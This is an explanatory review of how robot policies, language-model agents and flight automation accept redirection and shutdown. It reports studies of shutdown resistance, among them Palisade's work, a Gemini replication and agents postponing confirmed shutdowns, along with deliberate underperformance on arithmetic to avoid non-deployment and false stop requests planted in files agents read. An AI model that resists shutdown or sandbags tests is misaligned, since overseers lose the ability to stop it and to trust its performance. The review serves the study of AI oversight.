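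Zhenyang Chen and colleagues (2026) developed another training method, ReSteer. According to *DERAIL*, ReSteer looks for positions in which the instruction has little effect on the robot's movement, generates examples of switching tasks from those positions, and retrains the policy on those examples. *DERAIL* describes this process as relatively elaborate, but the method focuses the extra training where the policy responds least to language.

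A robot's owner would probably choose among these methods based on whether they can retrain the model. Steering and re-entry work with an already trained policy, but both slow its decisions. While active, Wang and colleagues' method makes each decision take about two and a half times as long. Training on switches adds no correction at run time, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as a good switch. The published tests of all three methods involve changes between tasks the robot already knows, so they do not show that a robot could accept a goal its designers had not thought of.

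### Wrong goal, unused instruction or unfamiliar position

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, offer the best evidence on whether these robots misunderstand their goal or ignore language. They gave six models a familiar LIBERO-Object scene with a request for a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went where the scene's usual task would have taken them. The instruction had hardly any effect on these three, so they failed because they were insensitive to language.

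The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, headed for the place where the newly requested object had been during training, even though it was no longer there. They responded to the new instruction, but they had learned to associate an object's name with a location. That is very close to the CoinRun agent's mistake, and it seems fair to call it goal misgeneralization. The term fits a little loosely, because the original definition concerns agents trained on rewards, while these policies learned mainly from demonstrations.

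The right and wrong goals can both influence the same model's movements. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised this to 64. Blocking the route that links the object's name to the camera image reduced it to zero. The model could use the image to find the object, but it usually relied on the remembered location instead.

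Mid-task failures are harder to classify. When a robot smoothly completes the wrong task, goal misgeneralization is a reasonable description. When it stalls or closes its gripper on nothing, its skill has failed too, probably because the arm is in a position that the demonstrations of the new task never covered. In *DERAIL*, wrong-task completions made up less than a fifth of the failures, although some of the rest were partial drifts toward another task. Both explanations therefore seem right for some robots, and unfamiliar positions account for a good part of the remaining failures. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include a change of goal halfway through, so the policies had little chance to learn how to respond to one.

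These results are not evidence that a robot prefers its old task. The policies produce movements that resemble their demonstrations, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they calculate what they would lose by switching, as the agents in the off-switch models do. If a preference caused the problem, it would be strange for it to appear in trials where the policy never received the old instruction, or to largely disappear when someone moved the arm. In the terms used for autopilots, these robots ignored the command without opposing or resisting it.

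The evidence also comes only from robot arms handling a few familiar objects, mostly in simulation, and many of the results rely on the same ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The largest drops came from policies that had not been trained to switch tasks, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that such training can remove much of the problem. An agent that plans over hours and can reason about being interrupted might fail for other reasons, and experiments with robot arms cannot rule that out.

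## Language-model agents interrupted or told to stop

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software, such as a web browser or a command line, choosing one action at a time until it judges the task done. Unlike the robot policies, it can reason in words about an interruption and how much of the old request still applies. Researchers have run separate tests of what these agents do when a user changes a request partway through and when someone tells them to stop.

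### Changing the request partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a forum. A language model rewrote each task as a faulty opening request and a later message correcting it. The message might add a missing detail, revise a wrong one or retract one that did not belong.

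The researchers first ran each agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed that run, sent the message 60 percent of the way through and let the agent carry on. They measured how quickly agents recovered with a success curve:

$$\mathrm{SR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k]$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the number of actions the agent needs after the message to complete task *i*. If an agent completes one of four tasks after 3 actions, another after 8, another after 20 and the last one never, its success rate is 50 percent at *k* = 10 and 75 percent at *k* = 20. In the experiment, success rates rose steeply until about the tenth action and then flattened. For example, when the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50 percent of the tasks by the tenth action and 55 percent by the thirtieth.

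An agent might also have reached the right answer without the message. Zou and colleagues therefore ran each task again without sending it and graded both runs against the final request. Their counts give these success rates, with the rate for runs that never received the message in parentheses:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
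| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revisions provide the clearest evidence that the agents used the messages, because an agent working from a wrong date or product almost never reached the right answer without one. Retractions made less difference. Opus completed 30 percent of the retraction tasks without being told that the user had dropped a requirement, so many of the retractions were probably unnecessary, although the researchers had checked that they were needed.

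In one failed run, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university and then gave a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong trip.

Zou and colleagues also sent the message at other points in the run. Opus did better when the message came later, completing 47 percent of tasks when it came 20 percent of the way through and 57 percent when it came 80 percent of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse the later the message comes. But their published figures for Haiku and DeepSeek match each other at three of the four points, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

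### Failing to adapt or failing the task

Opus 4.5 failed 45 percent of the tasks with an added detail, but it would have failed some of them anyway. The runs without the message give a lower bound on what an agent could be expected to achieve. An upper bound would require runs with the complete request from the start, which InterruptBench does not include. For any model and type of change, the agent succeeded without the message but failed with it on at most 10 of the 165 tasks, and some of those cases may be due to chance.

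In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison, though mostly in conversations that ended with a single answer. Eight models received the same final task either in one message or through a long exchange in which a simulated user replaced details and withdrew requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full marks on 59 percent of 125 tasks with the single message and on 18 percent with the most heavily revised conversation. The other seven models' scores fell by 34 to 45 percentage points.

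The length of the conversation explains little of this. In a control test, the user stated the whole task at the start and then made remarks that changed nothing, for the same number of turns. The average score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 when the task came in a single message and 0.47 when the user revised it during the conversation. In another test, giving the model a correct list of the current requirements raised its average from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below the single-message score. Old instructions therefore seem to reduce performance to some extent even when the model has been told which ones still apply.

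InterruptBench's timing is another weakness, because two agents 60 percent of the way through their runs may be at different stages of the task. In *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another model monitors the agent and releases each change when the agent reaches a milestone, a stage that any successful run must reach, such as seeing flight search results. Agents reached the first milestone 57 percent of the way through their runs on average, close to InterruptBench's setting, but on a typical task the earliest and latest agents were 36 percentage points apart.

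The benchmark has 181 web tasks. Some changes to the goal add a requirement and some replace one. Others replace one only under a condition the agent has to check, such as accepting an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks fully completed | Suitable response just after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
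| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% |

The last column shows how a model judged each agent's next few actions, which is a weak predictor of how the task will end. Opus 5.5 met 68 percent of the changed requirements when its initial response was judged suitable, compared with 63 percent when it was not.

Many of these failures may have nothing to do with the changes. For 30 tasks that only add requirements, the researchers also gave the agents the whole request at the start. Adding the requirements in stages raised the score in 32 percent of the comparisons, lowered it in 28 percent and made no difference in the rest. Opus 5.5 did worse with staged requirements, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better. These results do not contradict the large losses that Zhang, Cao and colleagues found, because nothing the user said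 in these 30 tasks became out of date.

*DynaRev* also offers some evidence that redirecting an agent works better than stopping and restarting it. When the researchers combined all the instructions into one current request at each change and left the browser as it was, DeepSeek's model met 72 percent of the requirements instead of 65 percent, in fewer actions. Resetting the browser lowered the figure to 59 percent because the agent had to redo its work.

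Tests of coding agents best separate the two kinds of failure. In *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers save an agent's work partway through a task and have the agent continue from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67 percent of the undisturbed continuations and 25 percent of the changed ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 62 and 18 percent. Both agents succeeded in most of the undisturbed continuations, so ordinary failure cannot explain most of the drop.

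However, those figures do not measure how well agents follow a new goal. Only 3 of the 12 kinds of change concern what the user wants, and the others include edits by colleagues and changes in how tools work. The changed runs must also pass extra checks, such as whether the agent looked at the current state of the project before finishing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests after removing a feature that a collaborator had just added.

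Agents that carry out a new request can still neglect an older one. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behavior on the first attempt in 77 percent of cases, but some of those programs did not meet earlier requirements. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) found a similar gap in voice assistants. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded on 70 percent of changed requests but gave users all the results it owed them in only 15 percent of cases.

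### Telling an agent to stop

A veto should be easier to follow than a changed goal, because the agent does not have to work out a new one. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models failed to comply with shutdown when a task was unfinished, at rates that depended on how the instruction was worded. Thorstad discusses this experiment. The off-switch models give a reason to expect such behavior, but researchers disagree about whether that reason explains these results.

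Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the instructions did not make clear which command took priority. The company's interpretability team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user asked the model to work through a series of math problems and submit all the answers. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. If it allowed the shutdown, it could not submit its answers, so the notice conflicted with the task.

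| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

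Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Trying to submit the answers early counted as a failure, so the 7 percent overstates the model's defiance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The model's written reasoning fits the team's explanation. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its task, or at least avoid losing its work. In 89 percent of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up a key will end the game early might take the announcement for another puzzle.

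Google DeepMind's team sees the results as evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. The team does not claim that the clearer wording would work everywhere, or that the models have no preference for staying on.

Palisade Research, which ran the original study, had also tried clearer wording. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told models in one prompt that they must allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Most models then complied more often, but some still failed to comply, and Grok 4's failure rate rose from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade said that ambiguity and a survival drive "can't be the whole explanation". It thought the most likely cause was that reinforcement learning had taught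 some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, but said this needed further work.

Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than its own. The team takes this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. That seems right for Gemini and the two OpenAI models, but the team did not test Grok 4. Palisade's sentence also no longer seems ambiguous.

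Another result counts against ambiguity as the full explanation. Schlatter and colleagues found that models followed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the opening text in which developers set an agent's rules, than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt priority. If ambiguity about which instruction ranked higher were the only cause, putting the shutdown instruction in the system prompt should have made models follow it more often.

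### Separating confusion from a habit of finishing

Google DeepMind's results are good evidence against a strong preference for staying on. A model with that preference should also have resisted shutdown after finishing the task, especially when it learned that it would be wiped. But the results do not show whether the resistance came from confusion or from a trained habit of finishing tasks. A model with that habit would also stop readily once the task was done, and a sufficiently forceful instruction might overcome the habit even if the model was not confused.

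A commenter on the analysis similarly argued that the models do recognize that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, as the theory predicts, but for now give more weight to following an explicit instruction. Another commenter replied that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists only to complete a task in its prompt, the user can put a limit on it in the same prompt. That would not work on a model that had acquired a lasting goal of its own in training.

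A developer could help tell confusion from habit by asking the model beforehand which instruction has priority. If the model answers correctly but still carries on with the task, confusion about priority is a poor explanation. The developer could test Palisade's explanation by comparing versions of the same model from before and after it was trained to complete tasks.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, suggest a simpler check. If clarifying the priorities removes a behavior, ambiguity probably caused it. They tried this on a test in which a document told models that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50 percent in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs, and clearer versions of the test cut this to between 4 and 7 percent. They reported the same effect for o3. In the discussion of a related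 article, *Why did my model do that?*, a commenter disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behavior. One of the researchers replied that they regretted stating the claim so strongly because they had not been able to read all of o3's reasoning.

A model may also disobey because it misunderstands the task. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, told twelve models to wait in a game where acting early would earn more. Qwen3-30B-A3B disobeyed in 13 of 20 trials, but only in the final round, because it treated the session as already over. Claude Opus 4.6 disobeyed in 19 of 20, often describing the instruction as a test or an attempt to manipulate it. The two models therefore differed much more than their failure counts suggest. Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, waited every time.

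### Whether the request is genuine

An agent may be unsure who is telling it to stop, as well as which instruction comes first. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded conversations and gave agents a way to check a digital signature from their operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. On average, agents failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of tests, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 percent of tests on each set.

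The researchers also ran the two sets of benchmark tasks without the signature check. On command-line tasks, failure rates were lower with the check, falling from 23 percent to zero for Fable 5 and from 47.5 percent to 11.7 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B. But anyone can stop an agent that obeys every stop request. When the researchers planted a false request in files and query results that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 in one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* would call an agent like Gemini submissive, at least in this respect. The signature check gave agents a way to be corrigible without obeying everyone.

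Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. Such cases made up 61 percent of the few failures in recorded conversations with real developers. For example, Kimi K3 postponed a confirmed shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Palisade's explanation fits these cases better than doubt about the sender does.

The evidence does not settle the matter, because the instructions listed postponing and refusing among the agent's options, which might have suggested that both were acceptable. In 18.5 percent of the classified failures in the developer conversations, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Their tests cannot detect an agent that prevents people from asking it to stop.

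### Two instructions and two modes

The closest cockpit parallel to this ambiguity is a conflict between what the pilot is trying to do and the autopilot's mode, as at Nagoya, where the first officer was trying to land while the autopilot was flying a go-around. The Gemini experiment had a similar conflict between finishing the math problems and allowing the shutdown. In both cases, the machine could work against the person's latest command without any concern for its own survival.

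But at Nagoya the crew were confused, whereas in the experiment the model apparently was. A pilot who knew the A300 well could have predicted what its autopilot would do. A language model has to infer from the wording which instruction takes priority, and it may not reach the same answer every time. With the advance warning, Gemini complied at once in 84 percent of runs but not in the rest, although its instructions were the same. An operator has no mode display to check beforehand. Asking the agent which instruction it is putting first would help, but only if its answer matches what it then does.

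Clearer wording is similar to training pilots to disconnect the autopilot before they take over. It worked in every run that Google DeepMind's team tried and takes almost no effort, but users have to think of the right sentence before they know they will need it. The FAA's override rule protects even pilots who don't disconnect the autopilot first. An agent that stops reliably only if its user has ranked the instructions in advance would not meet that standard, even if ambiguity explained every failure.

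## Building flight automation that can be stopped and redirected

A flight planner built by NASA researchers takes its priorities as numbers that the user can see and change, whereas a language-model agent has to infer them from wording. The planner is easy to redirect, partly because it only recommends a route and leaves the flying to someone else. A neural network that moves the controls itself is harder to redirect. One established protection lets a simpler system take over from the network, but this stops the network without giving it a new goal.

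### A planner with adjustable goals

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends an airport when a flight cannot continue to its destination, for instance because a passenger is critically ill. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a version for a ground operator who monitors up to 30 aircraft. The planner scores airports on factors such as weather, fuel use, distance and landing risk, then combines the scores into a ranking. The operator starts it by choosing one of 13 "plays", such as a medical emergency. Each play has preset weights for the factors and a checklist that divides the work between the operator and the automation. If the operator disagrees with the weights, they can change them with sliders and ask for a new ranking.

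In one medical emergency, the planner put Cheyenne ahead of Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne's trauma center was only 3 nautical miles from the airport and Denver's was further away. To see how a slider can reverse such a ranking, suppose the planner simply adds up the weighted scores:

$$\text{total}(a) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(a).$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is airport *a*'s score out of 10 on factor *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that factor's weight. The scores below are made up. The trauma center has a weight of 5, landing safety has a weight of 2, and the operator changes only the weight on arrival time.

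| Airport | Arrival time | Trauma center | Landing safety | Total, time weight 3 | Total, time weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 6 | 9 | 8 | 79 | 109 |
| Denver | 9 | 5 | 8 | 68 | 113 |

Denver takes the lead once the weight on arrival time passes about 6.7.

The planner recalculates the ranking from the current weights every time, so a change of goal leaves nothing of the old one behind. The robot policies and language models in the earlier experiments did not drop their old goals so completely. The planner takes its priorities as an input, whereas a trained network may have learned its goal along with everything else. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues point out in *Human-Automation Teaming* that their system's knowledge came from programmers, not from learning. They also let only the human execute the final action, so a user can veto a diversion by doing nothing.

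The sliders only let the operator trade off factors that the designers thought of. Shively, Lachter and colleagues note in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that a pilot may know more than the automation about the hospitals near an airport, and the pilot can't tell it that a hospital is full by changing the weight on distance. They suggest a scratch pad where the operator enters their own plan and the automation estimates its risk, fuel use and arrival time. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* proposes a cockpit assistant that takes a high-level intention from the crew, such as passenger comfort. Stating an intention is quicker than setting six sliders, but the assistant then has to turn "comfort" into particular priorities, and the crew need to see how it has done so.

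### What happened when people used the planner

In an early test with five dispatchers and five pilots, users could adjust the weights. But one user reported to Battiste and colleagues not always being sure whether the tool was prioritizing weather, distance or time, and so relying more on personal judgment. In cockpit terms, the planner was directable but not observable enough. The next version displayed the weights above the recommendations and each airport's figures below.

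Brandt and colleagues tested that version with four dispatchers and two pilots. Each worked through two 50-minute scenarios of about six diversions, once with the weights, explanations and electronic checklists and once without them. All six preferred the fuller version. On a nine-point scale, their confidence in the diversions they chose averaged 7.8 with the added features and 6.3 without. They also rated the planner's own recommendations as more acceptable, but with six people that difference could easily be due to chance. They were still reluctant to let the planner decide for them.

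In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues analyzed what the same six people did and found that each change of flight plan took an average of 101 seconds with the added features and 64 seconds without them. But the participants rated their workload lower with the features. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but they had no measure of that.

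Operators' use of the sliders varied widely between emergencies. Five of the six changed the weight on distance for a lavatory fire, but only one changed any weight for a wheel well fire, and only one did for the medical emergency. When nearly everyone changes the same setting, the preset is probably wrong, so a record of these corrections would help the people who choose the presets.

The researchers later put the tools on a tablet in a cockpit simulator, where 12 airline pilots each flew three short emergencies with them and three without. The pilots preferred having the tools, but Battiste and colleagues found no difference in the pilots' ratings of workload, trust or situational awareness. Five of the 12 never moved a slider, and two others used the sliders on only one flight. All of these comparisons tested a package of features, so they can't show how much the adjustable weights contributed.

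Explanations may also affect how often people use their authority. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots choose diversions for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. When the automated planner gave only a recommended airport, the pilots checked its weather report or approach chart 62 to 65 percent of the time. When the planner also gave the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, with or without reasons, they checked 28 to 44 percent of the time. They trusted the planner most when it included the reasons.

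Less checking saves time if the planner is right. The study could not test what happens when it is wrong, because the planner always recommended the airport it had calculated to be best. Somewhat reassuringly, when the best available airport offered only a 40 to 65 percent chance of success, pilots looked at alternatives in about three-quarters of cases, however much explanation the planner gave.

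### A switch outside the learned component

A planner that only recommends actions leaves pilots time to object, but a neural network flying the aircraft may do something dangerous before anyone can react. Engineers also cannot check the network's behavior in every situation it might meet. Run-time assurance, which Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues describe as a filter on an unsafe primary controller, gives engineers something simpler to verify.

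The network proposes a movement of the controls, and a monitor predicts where that movement would take the aircraft. If the prediction is bad, a backup controller takes over. The backup may fly less efficiently than the network, but it is simple enough for engineers to analyze thoroughly. Let *S* be the set of states, meaning combinations of height, speed, attitude and so on, from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. If *x* is the current state and *f* predicts the next one, the command *u* that reaches the controls is

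$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{network}} & \text{if } f(x, u_{\text{network}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 feet per second toward a height it must not go below, and the backup can slow the descent by 5 feet per second every second. Leveling off then takes 4 seconds and uses up

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ feet.}$$

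The monitor checks once a second, and the aircraft loses 20 feet between checks if the network holds the descent steady. With 70 feet to spare, the monitor lets the network continue, because 50 feet will remain at the next check and the backup needs only 40. With 55 feet to spare, the monitor has to intervene, because waiting would leave only 35.

If the aircraft is in *S* at one step, either the network's command keeps it there for the next or the backup takes over from a state it can handle. This guarantees that the aircraft never leaves *S*, whatever the network commands, even if the network learned the wrong goal in training. Automatic ground avoidance on the F-16 works in much the same way, with the pilot in place of the network.

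That guarantee holds only if the prediction is accurate or the margins are large enough to cover its errors, and larger margins mean more interventions. The sensors must also be accurate. A monitor that relied on Lion Air 610's faulty angle-of-attack sensor could have taken control from a network that was flying well. *S* also protects only against dangers that someone has defined, so a monitor that checks only for stalls and terrain won't stop a network from landing at the wrong airport.

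Some evidence suggests that people like this division of labor. Agbeyibor and colleagues ran a flight simulator study in which 27 people worked with an AI pilot on a reconnaissance mission, and they examined run-time assurance among other capabilities. In a presentation on such teams, Agbeyibor (2024) reports that participants appreciated keeping full authority over navigation while the system helped them with weapon engagement zones, which left them free to plan further ahead. Agbeyibor also acknowledges that the participants' backgrounds were imbalanced and that the design limited comparison between the autonomous modes. Participants' approval of the arrangement also doesn't show that its monitor is correct.

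### Why the switch cannot supply a new goal

The same switch can enforce a human veto. Engineers can connect the pilot's disconnect button to it, so that pressing the button selects the backup regardless of the network's output. The command doesn't have to pass through the network, unlike the instruction to remain still in the robot tests, which did.

Redirection needs more than the ability to reject commands. Suppose the network is flying to one airport and the pilot wants another. The monitor can reject every command that leads toward the first airport, but that doesn't tell the network how to reach the second. The switch can only pass on commands from the network or the backup, so if neither is heading for the second airport, the aircraft won't go there. When the monitor returns control, the network goes back to its old goal and the monitor has to intervene again. The 737 MAX crews went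 through a similar cycle with MCAS, though they had to make the repeated corrections themselves.

Engineers can add redirection by giving the backup a target that the pilot can change, as in a conventional autopilot. The aircraft can then follow any heading or altitude the pilot selects, but it loses whatever the network did better. Engineers can also make the goal an input to the network and train it to accept changes during a maneuver, as Li and colleagues did for robot arms. They can't verify that the network will always follow its new goal, as they can with a simple backup, but the monitor still limits the damage if it doesn't. If the network can also plan ways to avoid being redirected, it may need something like Hudson's goal, which accepts updates.

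A third arrangement, suggested by NASA's planner, seems the most practical for now. A conventional planner holds the goal in a form the crew can inspect and change, and sends the network only the next short piece of the route. Training is then less likely to build a destination into the network. The network could still learn to ignore its input when the view outside usually reveals the route, as the robot policies did, so its training would have to include similar views with different routes.

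### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI by how much it leaves to people. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) summarizes the four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction with the AI |
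| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Works with the AI and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes in real time little or not at all |

A learned version of NASA's planner would be at Level 1, and a network flying under a pilot's supervision at Level 2. In an example from EASA's 2024 guidance on those two levels, reported by *Inside Unmanned Systems*, the flight crew can override and disconnect the system at any time. At Level 3, the human may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026).

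The conference paper says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA wants that person to have a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and it suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Listing recovery alongside override is sensible, since the crew of Ethiopian 302 stopped MCAS but could not recover the aircraft. The paper does not say how quickly a person must be able to intervene or how a system should take on a new goal.

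Most of this is still guidance or in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2 and covers supervised and unsupervised learning, leaving reinforcement learning for later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would carry the framework into the aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, with comments due by August 12. The September conference paper still listed both the concept paper and the 2025 specifications as proposals.

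The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA's guidance can bind a particular manufacturer before any general rule exists. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements a regulator sets for a novel design.

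The FAA's override rule, Section 25.1329, does not grade autopilots by how much they leave to the pilot, and its requirements are the same whether engineers wrote the control logic or trained it. A learned autopilot on a large US airliner would have to remain safe when the pilot pushes against it on the controls, just like any other autopilot. The rule is a firmer protection than a list of questions for the applicant, but it covers a narrower range of functions.

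### Abandoning a landing at 100 feet

Suppose a network is landing an airliner, and at 100 feet the crew learn that a truck has driven onto the runway. The aircraft is descending at 12 feet per second, so it will touch down in about 8 seconds. The monitor may not detect a problem, because the speed and flight path are right for a landing and its definition of safety does not include the truck, so someone has to press the button.

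Stopping the network is not enough, since an aircraft with nobody flying it will keep descending. The backup has to add thrust and raise the nose. If it slows the descent by 3 feet per second every second, and *t* is the time before it starts, the aircraft loses

$$12t + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 3} = 12t + 24 \text{ feet.}$$

| Time before the backup starts | Height lost | Lowest height |
|---|---|---|
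| 2 seconds | 48 feet | 52 feet |
| 4 seconds | 72 feet | 28 feet |
| 6 seconds | 96 feet | 4 feet |
| 7 seconds | 108 feet | The aircraft touches the runway |

The example is optimistic because it leaves out the time engines take to build up thrust. But it shows that a veto can work here if it comes with a standard go-around and the pilot acts quickly.

If another aircraft strays across from a parallel approach, the crew may have to turn as well as climb. A backup that always climbs straight ahead would accept the veto but not the redirection, much as the A320's go-around did in the breakout trials. A better backup would keep a heading that the crew had just selected and show them that the turn was pending. It might also have to delay the turn for a few seconds, because a steep bank at 100 feet could put a wingtip on the ground.

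The network could fly the whole maneuver only if it had learned how. One trained mainly on completed landings would have few examples of climbing away from just above a runway, and the sight of the runway might keep it landing, just as the sight of a gripper near a bowl kept the robot arm going. It would be safer to let the backup begin the climb, then give the network its new route once the aircraft reached a height and speed covered by the network's training. Wang and colleagues' robot arm did something similar when it moved to a familiar position before starting its new task.

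The crew has no time to adjust sliders at 100 feet, but it can make some of the choices earlier. Shively and colleagues propose "working agreements", which set out goals, procedures and responsibilities in advance so that a team can put them into effect quickly. Before starting the approach, a crew might agree with the automation that the go-around button means a straight climb to 400 feet, then a right turn. Pressing the button would then both veto the landing and give the automation its new goal. However, this works only for emergencies someone has anticipated, and a right turn would be a bad choice if the other aircraft was on that side.

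### When authority comes too late

In the truck example, a pilot who presses the button after 7 seconds has full authority and a working button, but the aircraft still reaches the runway. Critics of human oversight object that such authority is not real control, because the person lacks the time or information to use it. It can also be unfair, since the person may take the blame for an outcome they could not have changed. EASA touches on this when it asks who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

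The objection is right for decisions that leave only a few seconds, so an override requirement should say how long a person will have after the warning, and designers should test whether ordinary crews can respond in that time. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) argues that new standards are needed because operators of autonomous systems have increasingly become "interveners", and it includes methods for measuring response time. The tests should use people who don't know what is about to happen, and should time the action that stops the automation, which on Lion Air 610 came well after the captain's first reaction.

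Remote supervision makes the shortage of time worse. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one person on the ground oversaw three aircraft. That operator may cope well until one of them needs help. In an earlier NASA experiment, when a captain asked for assistance, the ground operator concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others. Battiste and colleagues concluded that someone else should then take over the remaining aircraft.

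An experiment with 35 airline pilots points the other way. Those who received a troubled aircraft with only a brief message performed as well as those who had been following the flight beforehand. Good displays apparently let them catch up fairly quickly. But the pilots were helping with diversions, which allow minutes to respond, so the result is weak evidence about landings.

The objection therefore has little force against NASA's planner, whose users had time to compare airports and change their minds, but it is strong against a veto at 100 feet. When there is too little time to ask, the automation may have to act first and let the person stop it, as the F-16 system does. Designers can also try to prompt the decision earlier. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) had airline pilots try, in a simulator, a digital assistant for stabilized approaches, in which the aircraft is settled at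 the right speed and on the right path. A warning of a poor approach at 500 feet would give a crew about 40 seconds before touchdown, enough to decide where they want to go as well as whether to stop.
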